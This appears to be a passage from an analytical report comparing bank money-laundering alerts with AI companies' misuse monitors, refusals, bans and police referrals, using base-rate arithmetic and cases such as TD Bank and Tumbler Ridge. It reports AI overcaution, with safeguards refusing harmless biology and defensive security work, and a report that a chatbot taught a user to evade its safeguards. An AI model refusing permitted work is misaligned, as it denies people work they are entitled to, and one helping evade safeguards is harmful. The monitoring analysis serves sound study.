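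FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 86% said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. This figure and the 11.7% could both be right, since an agent who opened one case in ten because of a report could truthfully say yes, though Anthony sees a conflict between them. FinCEN acknowledges that the survey is also weak evidence because too few users responded and nobody checked whether those who did were typical.

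The two measures have recently moved in opposite directions. According to Anthony, the share of IRS investigations that began with a report has fallen four years in a row. The share of cases recommended for prosecution that had a filing on the main subject rose slightly, from 87.3% in IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI releases FY24 BSA metrics, announces CI-FIRST initiative* (2025) to 88.6% a year later. Both percentages are three-year averages.

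### Reports that nobody opens

Law enforcement agencies never look at most currency transaction reports. GAO found that institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search tool. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems, which FinCEN doesn't track. When GAO included the available records from those systems, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023.

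A CTR records a transaction without accusing anyone, so one that nobody has opened yet is not a false alarm. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it each year would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

However, small CTRs sometimes matter. The IRS reports that 46% of its new investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a CTR below $20,000. The same was true of about two-thirds of the roughly 30 investigations that began solely with a CTR. A higher threshold would mostly remove reports that nobody reads, along with a few that start cases.

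### Why nobody knows the true error rate

All these figures describe what people did with alerts and reports, which is not the same as whether the suspicion was correct.

When a bank clears an alert, it records its own judgement. In PwC's outline of the standard process, the bank treats an alert it considers not suspicious as a false positive and does no further work on it. So if an analyst closes an alert on one of the dealer's seven ordinary-looking accounts, the bank will count a real launderer as a false positive.

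A SAR that nobody follows up may also be correct. Redhead notes that agencies sometimes leave reports unused because they have other priorities or too few staff. A bank could correctly report a man who launders $40,000 a year and hear nothing back, because no agent has time for a case that small.

Laundering that a bank misses rarely comes to light. Fraud victims complain to their bank, but one of Redhead's interviewees said that "launderers don't leave a calling card". Some banks check for missed laundering by investigating a sample of activity just below their alert thresholds. This can show that a threshold is too high, but it finds only laundering that the bank's analysts would recognise.

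These mistakes can matter a great deal even when they barely change the share of false alerts. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts, clears 960 and files SARs on the other 40 customers. It will say that 96% of its alerts were false. If 10 of those 40 customers are innocent and 20 of the 960 it cleared are launderers, the true figure is 95%, but the bank has let go 20 of the 50 launderers its software flagged.

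### What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

An AI company has the same trouble checking a monitor's verdicts once it is in use. To work out how many flags would be right, the company needs the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, which it can take from tests, and the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful.

The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it equals 100% minus the false discovery rate. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the formula:

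precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all conversations that are harmful and flagged. The bottom line adds those that are harmless and flagged.

Brown and colleagues' monitor, which compares requests from different accounts, had a recall of about 66% and a false-positive rate of 1.47% in its harder test. With those figures, a million conversations would give these results:

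| Harmful conversations | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,600 | 14,553 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 660 | 14,685 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 | 14,699 | 0.45% |

As in the earlier example of the bank's launderers, the monitor is equally accurate in every row, and the results differ only because harm is rarer in some rows than in others. In the middle row, about 4% of flags are right, close to the share of alerts that led to a SAR at the 19 banks. A reviewer who saw that rate might conclude that the monitor is useless, although it catches two-thirds of the harmful conversations.

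Multiplying odds, as in the earlier example of money transfers without a family tie, gives the same result. The monitor is about 45 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one (66% divided by 1.47%), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 45. That is far stronger evidence than a missing family tie, but harmful conversations are so rare that a flagged one is still unlikely to be harmful. For half the flags to be right when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor would have to keep catching 66% of harmful conversations while flagging only about one harmless conversation in 15,000.

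The precision figures are illustrative and probably too high. Recall was measured per campaign, meaning a whole harmful task spread over several conversations, but the false-positive rate was measured per conversation. Suppose each campaign has five conversations and the monitor has an independent 19% chance of flagging each conversation. It would then catch about 65% of campaigns, but precision in the first row would be about 12% instead of 31%. Recall also fell in the tests as harmless traffic grew, so it might not stay at 66% in the lower rows.

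### Adding a second review

Banks and AI companies both deal with this by having someone check the flags. Suppose a reviewer reads every conversation the monitor flags, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer receives 66 harmful conversations and 14,699 harmless ones. The reviewer confirms about 59 of the harmful conversations and 735 of the harmless ones, so precision rises from 0.45% to 7.5%.

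This assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, so a harmless conversation that the monitor wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to mislead the reviewer. That is often unrealistic. For example, a student's question about malicious software may look alarming to both for the same reason.

Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly confirms 60% of the harmless conversations that the monitor flagged. The reviewer could still be wrong about only 5% of harmless conversations picked at random, and so look just as good in a separate test. The table shows the precision in each case:

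| Harmful conversations | Monitor alone | With a reviewer, independent errors | With a reviewer, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 45% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 7.5% | 0.67% |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, adding another reviewer of the same quality would raise the bottom figure from 7.5% to about 59%. This gain is the reason to have several levels of review, as large banks do. But each level also loses some harmful conversations. Of the 100 in that row, the monitor catches 66, the first reviewer keeps 59 and the next keeps 53.

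AI monitors seem to share some errors. Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. But monitors that scored the assistant's actions, and two ready-made safety classifiers, flagged between 15% and 57% of the conversations in which the assistant had refused to help. If two monitors each flag 10% of harmless conversations independently, both will flag 1%. If each flags 40% of the conversations that end in a refusal, both will flag at least 16% of those, unless something makes them disagree.

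Levels of review inside a bank can share errors too. If the bank has recorded the butcher's shop as a consulting company, all three levels may find its cash deposits strange. Another review helps more when it adds new information, for example when an analyst phones the butcher and hears about her insurance.

The monitor in Brown and colleagues' tests partly follows this principle, because its final check looks at related requests from other accounts. The 1.47% is the rate after that check. However, the same AI model, with the same safety instructions, made both the first and final judgements. If it misread a harmless request the first time, it could easily do so again.

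## What false alarms cost and why institutions over-report

A bank that can't decide about the butcher's deposits has good reason to report her. If she is honest, the bank has lost some staff time. She never learns of the report, and US law protects the bank against lawsuits over it. But if she is a launderer and the bank didn't report her, regulators may fine it. Compliance staff call it defensive filing when a bank reports weak suspicions mainly to avoid such a penalty.

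AI companies have their own reasons for caution. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* attributes the controls at least partly to a report that users could get round the models' safeguards. However, when an AI company wrongly refuses a user, the user usually notices at once and can complain or go to a competitor.

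### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts worked out what fines do to a bank's reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, describes a bank, a government and a single money transfer, which is either laundering or legal. They act in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer. Monitoring costs money and gives a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
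2. If it has monitored the transfer, the bank decides whether to report it. A report also costs money, and it can't convey how suspicious the bank is.
3. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting a legal transfer.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the signal is right 80% of the time. It is therefore high for 80 of the laundering transfers and 180 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only these 260, about 31% of its reports are right. Of the 740 transfers it doesn't report, 20 (2.7%) are laundering.

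In the model, the government investigates harder where laundering is more likely. If it has a 62% chance of establishing the truth about each reported transfer and a 5.4% chance for each unreported one, it catches about 50 launderers. If the bank reports everything, the government can't tell the suspicious transfers from the rest, so it investigates them all equally, with a 20% chance of establishing the truth about each.

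| What the bank does | Reports | Reports that are right | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 0 | | 20 |
| Reports only high signals | 260 | 31% | 50 |
| Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 20 |

In every row, the government finds out the truth about 200 transfers. It is no better off when the bank reports every transfer than when the bank reports none, and the bank spends much more.

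The fine determines which row the bank chooses. After a low signal, the bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect if it stays silent:

expected fine = chance of laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine

For a low signal the two chances are 2.7% and 5.4%, which multiply to about 0.15%. If a report costs $100, the bank will start reporting low signals once the fine passes about $68,000. If monitoring costs $50 per transfer, it is worthwhile for the bank only when the fine is at least about $18,000. Only fines between these two amounts produce useful reports. As fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started.

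The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates everything harder and the same fine gives the bank a stronger reason to report. If the harm grew by half in this example, the upper limit on the fine would fall from $68,000 to about $46,000, and a $60,000 fine that used to work would make the bank report everything. Cheaper reports, such as those drafted by software, also lower the limit. At $50 a report, it would be about $34,000. Better monitoring raises the limit, because the bank can ignore a low signal with more confidence.

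Takáts suggests smaller fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good record, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would pay nothing on average, but each extra report would still cost the bank that filed it.

The weakest assumption is that a report conveys only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A real suspicious activity report (SAR) contains names, account numbers and a written explanation. A detective who searches for the car wash owner by name will find the bank's report about as easily among five million as among one million. Excess reports are a bigger problem for agents who read through them looking for new cases.

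### Evidence of defensive filing

US data from the years before the paper fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Twenty years later, US agencies still felt the need to tell banks that a deposit near $10,000 does not by itself require a report.

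These trends cover only a few years, and other things changed at the same time. After the September 2001 attacks, agencies may have moved investigators from laundering to terrorism. Takáts also counts only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so a drug dealer whom a SAR helped convict of trafficking would not appear in the figures.

A study from Italy provides evidence against this. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare how reporting changed at banks after an on-site inspection with how it changed at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

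This is better evidence than the US trends because it compares banks over the same period. It is still consistent with the model, since Takáts also expects pressure to improve reporting until the pressure becomes excessive. Italian banks may have been under too little pressure before the inspectors came. Unlike a fine, an inspection can also show a bank what to look for.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

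In October 2024 the US arm of the Canadian bank TD pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, the first bank to do so, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). The criminal case and the settlements with regulators cost the bank about $3.09 billion.

TD had monitoring software, but the Department of Justice found that the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. It deliberately excluded most check activity and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most American wages and bill payments. From 2014 to 2022 it added no new monitoring rules, although it knew of gaps and was launching new products. Executives held to what they called a "flat cost paradigm", and the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes how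 the bank postponed and cancelled compliance projects.

Three money-laundering networks used TD Bank, one of them with help from five employees. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to file suspicious activity reports on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank's currency transaction reports were often late and sometimes misleading.

TD received five years' probation and several years of outside monitoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also restricted TD's growth (OCC, 2024). Other banks may worry more about a growth restriction than a fine, because they can't treat it as a one-off expense.

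TD's conduct fits the top row of the table. For years its managers seem to have judged that monitoring would cost more than any penalty. A regulator who had taken the "crying wolf" argument as a reason to be lenient with banks in general would have made this problem worse.

But regulators could penalise TD without second-guessing any analyst's judgement, because they only needed to see which kinds of transaction the software left out. A bank can avoid that sort of penalty by monitoring properly, but not by filing more reports on customers like the butcher. Fines for individual missed reports create the pressure that Takáts describes, because the only sure way to avoid them is to report nearly everybody. Other banks may still respond to TD's $3 billion penalty by over-reporting if they forget that it was for leaving whole kinds of transaction unmonitored.

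### The hours behind each report

Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and estimated that a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 21.41 hours of staff time. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares this with FinCEN's own estimate of 1.98 hours.

The two figures cover different work. FinCEN used to count only the time spent filling in the form, which it put at two hours. In 2020 it proposed adding the time staff spend reviewing a case and documenting the decision, including for cases that never become reports (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). Verafin (2020), a company that sells monitoring software, divides the process into six stages and notes that FinCEN still leaves out the first three. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the missing work includes reviewing alerts and turning some of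 them into cases.

That is where most false alarms end. The 19 large banks in the earlier survey reviewed about 25 alerts for every SAR they filed. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each of the 24 alerts that don't lead to a SAR, the bank spends eight hours on false alarms for every report it files.

The 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal 2025 would take about 5,300 people a full year at 1.98 hours each, or about 57,000 people at 21.41 hours each. The 21.41-hour figure is almost certainly too high, because the institute surveyed only very large banks. The money transfer businesses that file thousands of smuggling reports in nearly identical words can't be spending 21 hours on each. The 1.98-hour figure is too low for the reason Verafin gives.

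### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also cut its costs by dropping the customer. A small charity that sends money to Syria might bring in $400 a year in fees. If its transfers lead to two investigations a year, each taking 21.41 hours at $50 an hour, the bank spends more than $2,100 on them. It loses money on the charity even if every transfer is honest.

If a bank closes a charity's account, it may give no reason. Because suspicious activity reports (SARs) are confidential, the bank's safest course is to explain nothing to anybody. The charity then can't tell whether the bank suspected it of something or found it expensive to serve.

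When banks drop whole groups of customers like this, they call it de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer companies that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, which handled much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of money transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services, although companies that had lost an account may have been more willing to answer. The Charity & Security Network found in 2017 that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and closures were much rarer.

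US policy has since turned against account closures, mainly for political reasons. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", meaning closing or refusing accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. It directed bank regulators to look for past cases and gave them 180 days, until early February 2026, to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks. The order left anti-money-laundering duties in place, so it does little to help a charity whose bank finds its account too expensive to monitor.

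### Refusals on ordinary traffic

AI companies most often respond to suspicion by refusing the request. Anthropic has measured how often one of its safeguards, Constitutional Classifiers, refuses harmless users. These programs check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

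In 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, which could be due to chance. The following year, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests over a month of real use. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but the drop is uncertain because it is measured against the uncertain 2025 figure.

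The newer system works in two stages. The first check takes little compute, so it screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check, which makes the decision. The first check can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, and the user never notices them.

Even a mistaken refusal rate of 0.05%, or one harmless request in 2,000, can be high for the people it affects. If one harmless request in 1,000 concerned advanced biology or chemistry, and every mistaken refusal fell on those requests, the system would refuse half of them. A virologist could find the service nearly useless even though its average refusal rate was low.

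### Blocked biologists and security teams

This problem became public when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. At release, the model's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall but far more often in some fields, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay it for everyone by weeks or months.

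In most cases a block sends the question to a less capable Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a block with text someone else wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that users pay for some blocked requests, including those in biology, even if the block comes before any answer. The company says it charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

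Security researchers complained within a day of Fable's launch. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model refused even to read a blog post that had some connection with security. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, because a team that relies on a model during an attack needs it to respond.

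Older models had the same weakness. In the student defence competition described earlier, Campbell and colleagues found that models most often refused some of the most plainly defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software.

Complaints did have some effect. The biology rules rewritten in August cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the successor model would interrupt programmers for security reasons about 60% less often per session. But because the new model was more capable, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for it in cybersecurity and accepted that it would still block some harmless work.

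Users can complain only about what they notice. Fable 5 at first switched some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers found this in a 319-page safety document and objected. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the switch visible within days. A bank's customer has no such opportunity to find out and object.

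Refusals also do less good if the user can get the answer elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) described a test in which two researchers asked AI models how a chemical treatment removes human cells from a patient's sample so that doctors can look for the DNA of microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four leading open-weight models answered. The expert who wrote the question rated the two best open-weight answers above the older Claude model's. The test covered only one question, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience a researcher without keeping the information from anybody.

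### Bans and appeals

A ban harms the user more than a refusal, because it stops all their work at once. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table's figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the ban figures for late 2025 from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the figures for 2026 from its July update. The appeals figures for late 2025 are the company's, as repeated by No AI Lockout, a group that campaigns against such bans.

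| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have begun to ban on weaker evidence, or it may have changed how it handles appeals. The totals can't show why successful appeals rose faster, partly because they mix suspected misuse with other breaches, such as using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it.

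They also don't show how many bans were mistaken. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the total for early 2026, but only about one banned user in 29 appealed. If the others had been wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That estimate is probably far too high, since an honest user has more reason to appeal than someone running 5,000 fake accounts. Still, some honest users will have given up or opened a new account instead of appealing. The company also judges the appeals itself, much as a bank's analysts check the bank's own alerts.

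Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that individual users banned for misuse can still log in to export their data. This lets them keep old conversations, but it doesn't help a programmer who needs the assistant to meet a deadline that afternoon.

### How much evidence each response needs

A company can weigh these costs against the harm it hopes to prevent. It should act on a suspicion when

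p × loss prevented > (1 − p) × cost to an innocent user

where p is the probability that the user means harm. Rearranged, p has to exceed the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the loss prevented.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a user might be preparing a phishing attack or running a drill for staff. A real attack would cost the target $100,000. A clarifying question deters one attacker in 100, so it prevents an average of $1,000 of damage per attacker. A refusal stops only one in five, and a ban only two in five, because some attackers come back or use another model.

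| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Loss prevented if the user is an attacker | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | $0.10 | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Refusal | $20 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ban | $2,000 | $40,000 | 1 in 21 |

A question is worth asking on very slight evidence because an honest user can answer it in a few seconds. A ban requires evidence hundreds of times stronger, even though it prevents the most damage.

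A response can pass the test and still be worse than another response. At p = 5%, a ban passes, with an expected benefit of $2,000 and an expected cost of $1,900. But a refusal has an expected benefit of $1,000 and an expected cost of only $19, so its net benefit is $981, compared with $100 for the ban. In this example, a ban is the better choice only when p is above 9%. When one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 4% of the flags from the cross-account monitor described earlier would be correct, so the company should refuse the flagged requests but not ban the users.

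The same rule explains why banks over-report. A bank that considers only its own interests weighs the fine it expects to avoid, not the loss a report would prevent. It also counts its own staff time but not the customer's trouble. If the fine is large enough, the bank will report almost any suspicion.

A large enough estimate of harm has the same effect on an AI company. Anthropic justified blocking nearly all biology questions by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. If the loss might run to billions of dollars, even a one-in-a-million suspicion can justify a refusal. Anthropic blocked the scientists described earlier, for example, over possible bioweapon research. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days but could not be certain that anyone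 intended harm.

By this rule, uncertainty about intent did not justify leaving the accounts alone. But the rule counts only the loss that a response prevents. If an open-weight model would give the same answer, a refusal prevents almost none of the possible harm, however severe, and the honest scientist still bears the full burden of being refused.

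## When a suspicion is passed to the authorities

Unlike a refusal or a ban, a report to the authorities involves people who can search a house or make an arrest, and the company has little control over what they do next. Banks report customers under detailed legal rules, while AI companies mostly write their own rules for reporting users. OpenAI's rules came under scrutiny in February 2026, when a user it had banned eight months earlier killed eight people in Canada.

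### What the law attaches to a suspicious activity report

Once a bank has reason to suspect the dealer with the car wash, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), even if it wants to keep him as a customer. This duty stops banks from competing for criminals' business by promising not to report them.

The 30-day deadline keeps the bank from delaying its report indefinitely, but it suits financial crime better than emergencies. When a matter needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still under way, US rules require the bank to phone law enforcement as well as file the report.

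Without protection from lawsuits, banks might report only what they could prove in court. The protection covers both the report and the failure to tell the customer about it, so the butcher would probably have no claim even if the bank had been careless. A federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled in 1997 that the bank must have had a good-faith suspicion, but one in New York ruled in 1999 that it doesn't need to have acted in good faith.

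The secrecy rule affects the customer most. Bank staff who reveal a SAR can face criminal penalties, because a launderer who knew about the report could move his money, destroy papers or threaten the cashier who noticed him. Secrecy also helps innocent people, because a landlord or employer can't easily find out that a bank once suspected them. But the butcher can't correct a report that describes her shop as a consulting company. If she sues the bank over something else and demands a copy, the bank has to refuse and inform FinCEN.

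### The office between the bank and the police

Banks send these reports to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects them, compares them with other information and passes useful material to investigators. FATF's standards call for every country to have one. The American unit, FinCEN, lets hundreds of agencies search its database directly. Canada's unit, FINTRAC, does not let the police search its database, but sends them information when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would help them investigate or prosecute an offence such as money laundering.

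A weak suspicion from a Canadian bank therefore has to pass a second test before a police officer sees it. In the United States, a similar report usually stays in the database until somebody searches for the name. Either way, a bank can report the butcher on thin evidence without sending an officer to her door, but a correct report can also wait too long.

AI companies have a similar reporting system for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report any such material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. OpenAI says NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to a law enforcement agency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, although several reports can concern the same user or file.

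Child abuse images are illegal whatever the sender's purpose, and software can recognise known ones by their digital fingerprints, so a reviewer seldom has to guess what the sender intends. Reviewers do have to guess when a user threatens violence. No clearing house receives reports of such threats, so OpenAI and Anthropic contact law enforcement themselves if they think a user may attack someone.

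### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided not to.

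O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Staff had reviewed the account for rule breaches and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because staff found no "credible and imminent planning".

In February 2026 the same person, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). After her name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account she had used, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It reported that account to the police.

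Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

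According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the change started before the attack, when the company already had the old case on file. She mentions no review of accounts banned under the earlier criteria. When regulators find a bank's monitoring too weak, they often order it to review old transactions, which the industry calls a lookback. OpenAI could have done a small lookback by rereading the most serious cases among its bans for violence.

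The June decision may still have been correct under OpenAI's rule at the time. The attack was eight months away, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the threat looked credible, because most of the conversations remain private. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports the province's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations.

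By late September an American journalist had revealed some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they indicated the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI's safeguards failed as well as its reporting.

Nobody can know whether a phone call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police could have checked whether the user had access to guns, which OpenAI couldn't do. But they might have visited once, found no crime and left.

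### Three conversations under two standards

A bank needs only a reason to suspect, which can be an oddity it can't explain. OpenAI's standard in June 2025 required credible and imminent planning. Three invented conversations show how far apart these are:

1. Over four evenings, a user describes a gunman walking through a school. He names no real school, asks for no practical help and never says that he is writing a story.
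2. The man with a grudge against his former manager asks for a plan to hurt him, then writes that he will be at the office entrance when it opens on Friday.
3. A woman writes that she could kill her sister for leaving her to look after their mother. She then asks for help with an email about sharing the work.

| Conversation | "Reason to suspect" | "Credible and imminent planning" |
|---|---|---|
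| School scenes | Report, because nothing explains them | No report, because there is no target, weapon or date |
| Former manager | Report | Report, because there is a target, a place and a day |
| Sister | No report, because angry people often talk this way | No report |

The school scenes are the difficult case because they could come from a horror writer, a frightened pupil or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's current criteria fall between the two columns. The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a reviewer can now find one even if the user hasn't stated a target or date. OpenAI says it would now report the June 2025 account, which seems to have resembled the first conversation.

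The "reason to suspect" standard protects the woman from being reported only if reviewers can use common sense. If the company could be fined for each attacker it failed to report, its reviewers would have the same motive to report her as a bank has to report the butcher.

### The case for reporting earlier

The deaths in Tumbler Ridge are the strongest evidence for a lower reporting threshold. OpenAI's staff had already found and read the conversations, so reporting them would have taken little extra work. The police may also have information that the company lacks, such as a neighbour's complaint or a record of a gun purchase. An officer who has visited a user's house twice could be seriously concerned by a school scene that a reviewer in California would consider unimportant.

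OpenAI usually makes 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. At a meeting, some employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

The evidence needed for a referral depends partly on how the police respond. Suppose 10,000 users a year write something like the school scenes, and two of them later attack. The police visit all 10,000, and a visit to an attacker has a 25% chance of preventing the attack. If an attack kills eight people and each death is valued at a loss of $10 million, a visit to an attacker prevents an average loss of $20 million. But only one user in 5,000 is an attacker, so the average benefit of a visit is $4,000.

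These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on how much a visit harms an innocent person and how often it stops an attacker. A polite ten-minute talk on the doorstep probably costs an innocent person less than $4,000, so it would pass the test, leaving aside police time, but an arrest would not. If visits stopped one attacker in 40 instead of one in four, the benefit would fall to $400, and even the polite talk might not be worth it.

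### The case against

In this example, the police would visit 9,998 people who were never going to attack anyone. After a few hundred such visits, officers would probably start to rush, which would make them less likely to stop the two attackers.

Some visits would also go badly. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom investigators accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

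His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they would help his defense if they treated the plans as fiction and would probably hurt it if they tried to talk him out of them. But the referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true.

People in distress may also stop confiding in chatbots. A commentator in UnHerd (2026) wrote that users try out "ideas, personas, fantasies and confessions" with chatbots in a way they don't with search engines. Someone who expects the police to read a confession may keep it private, and then neither ChatGPT nor a reviewer can point them to help. It is unknown how many people would do this.

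OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument in the case of suicide. In 2025, its post *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy, but might report threats against others. A person can be a danger to both themselves and others, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was, and a user in that state can't be expected to know which rule applies. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the angry response to the disclosure that OpenAI might report users. Six months later, the public was angry that OpenAI had not reported one.

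OpenAI has since added milder responses than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These steps harm an innocent user much less than a police visit does. But ending the chat cuts off a person who may have been talking to nobody else.

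### What one attack did to the threshold

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year allows a rough comparison. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make 800 referrals a year, about 27 to 53 times as many as before.

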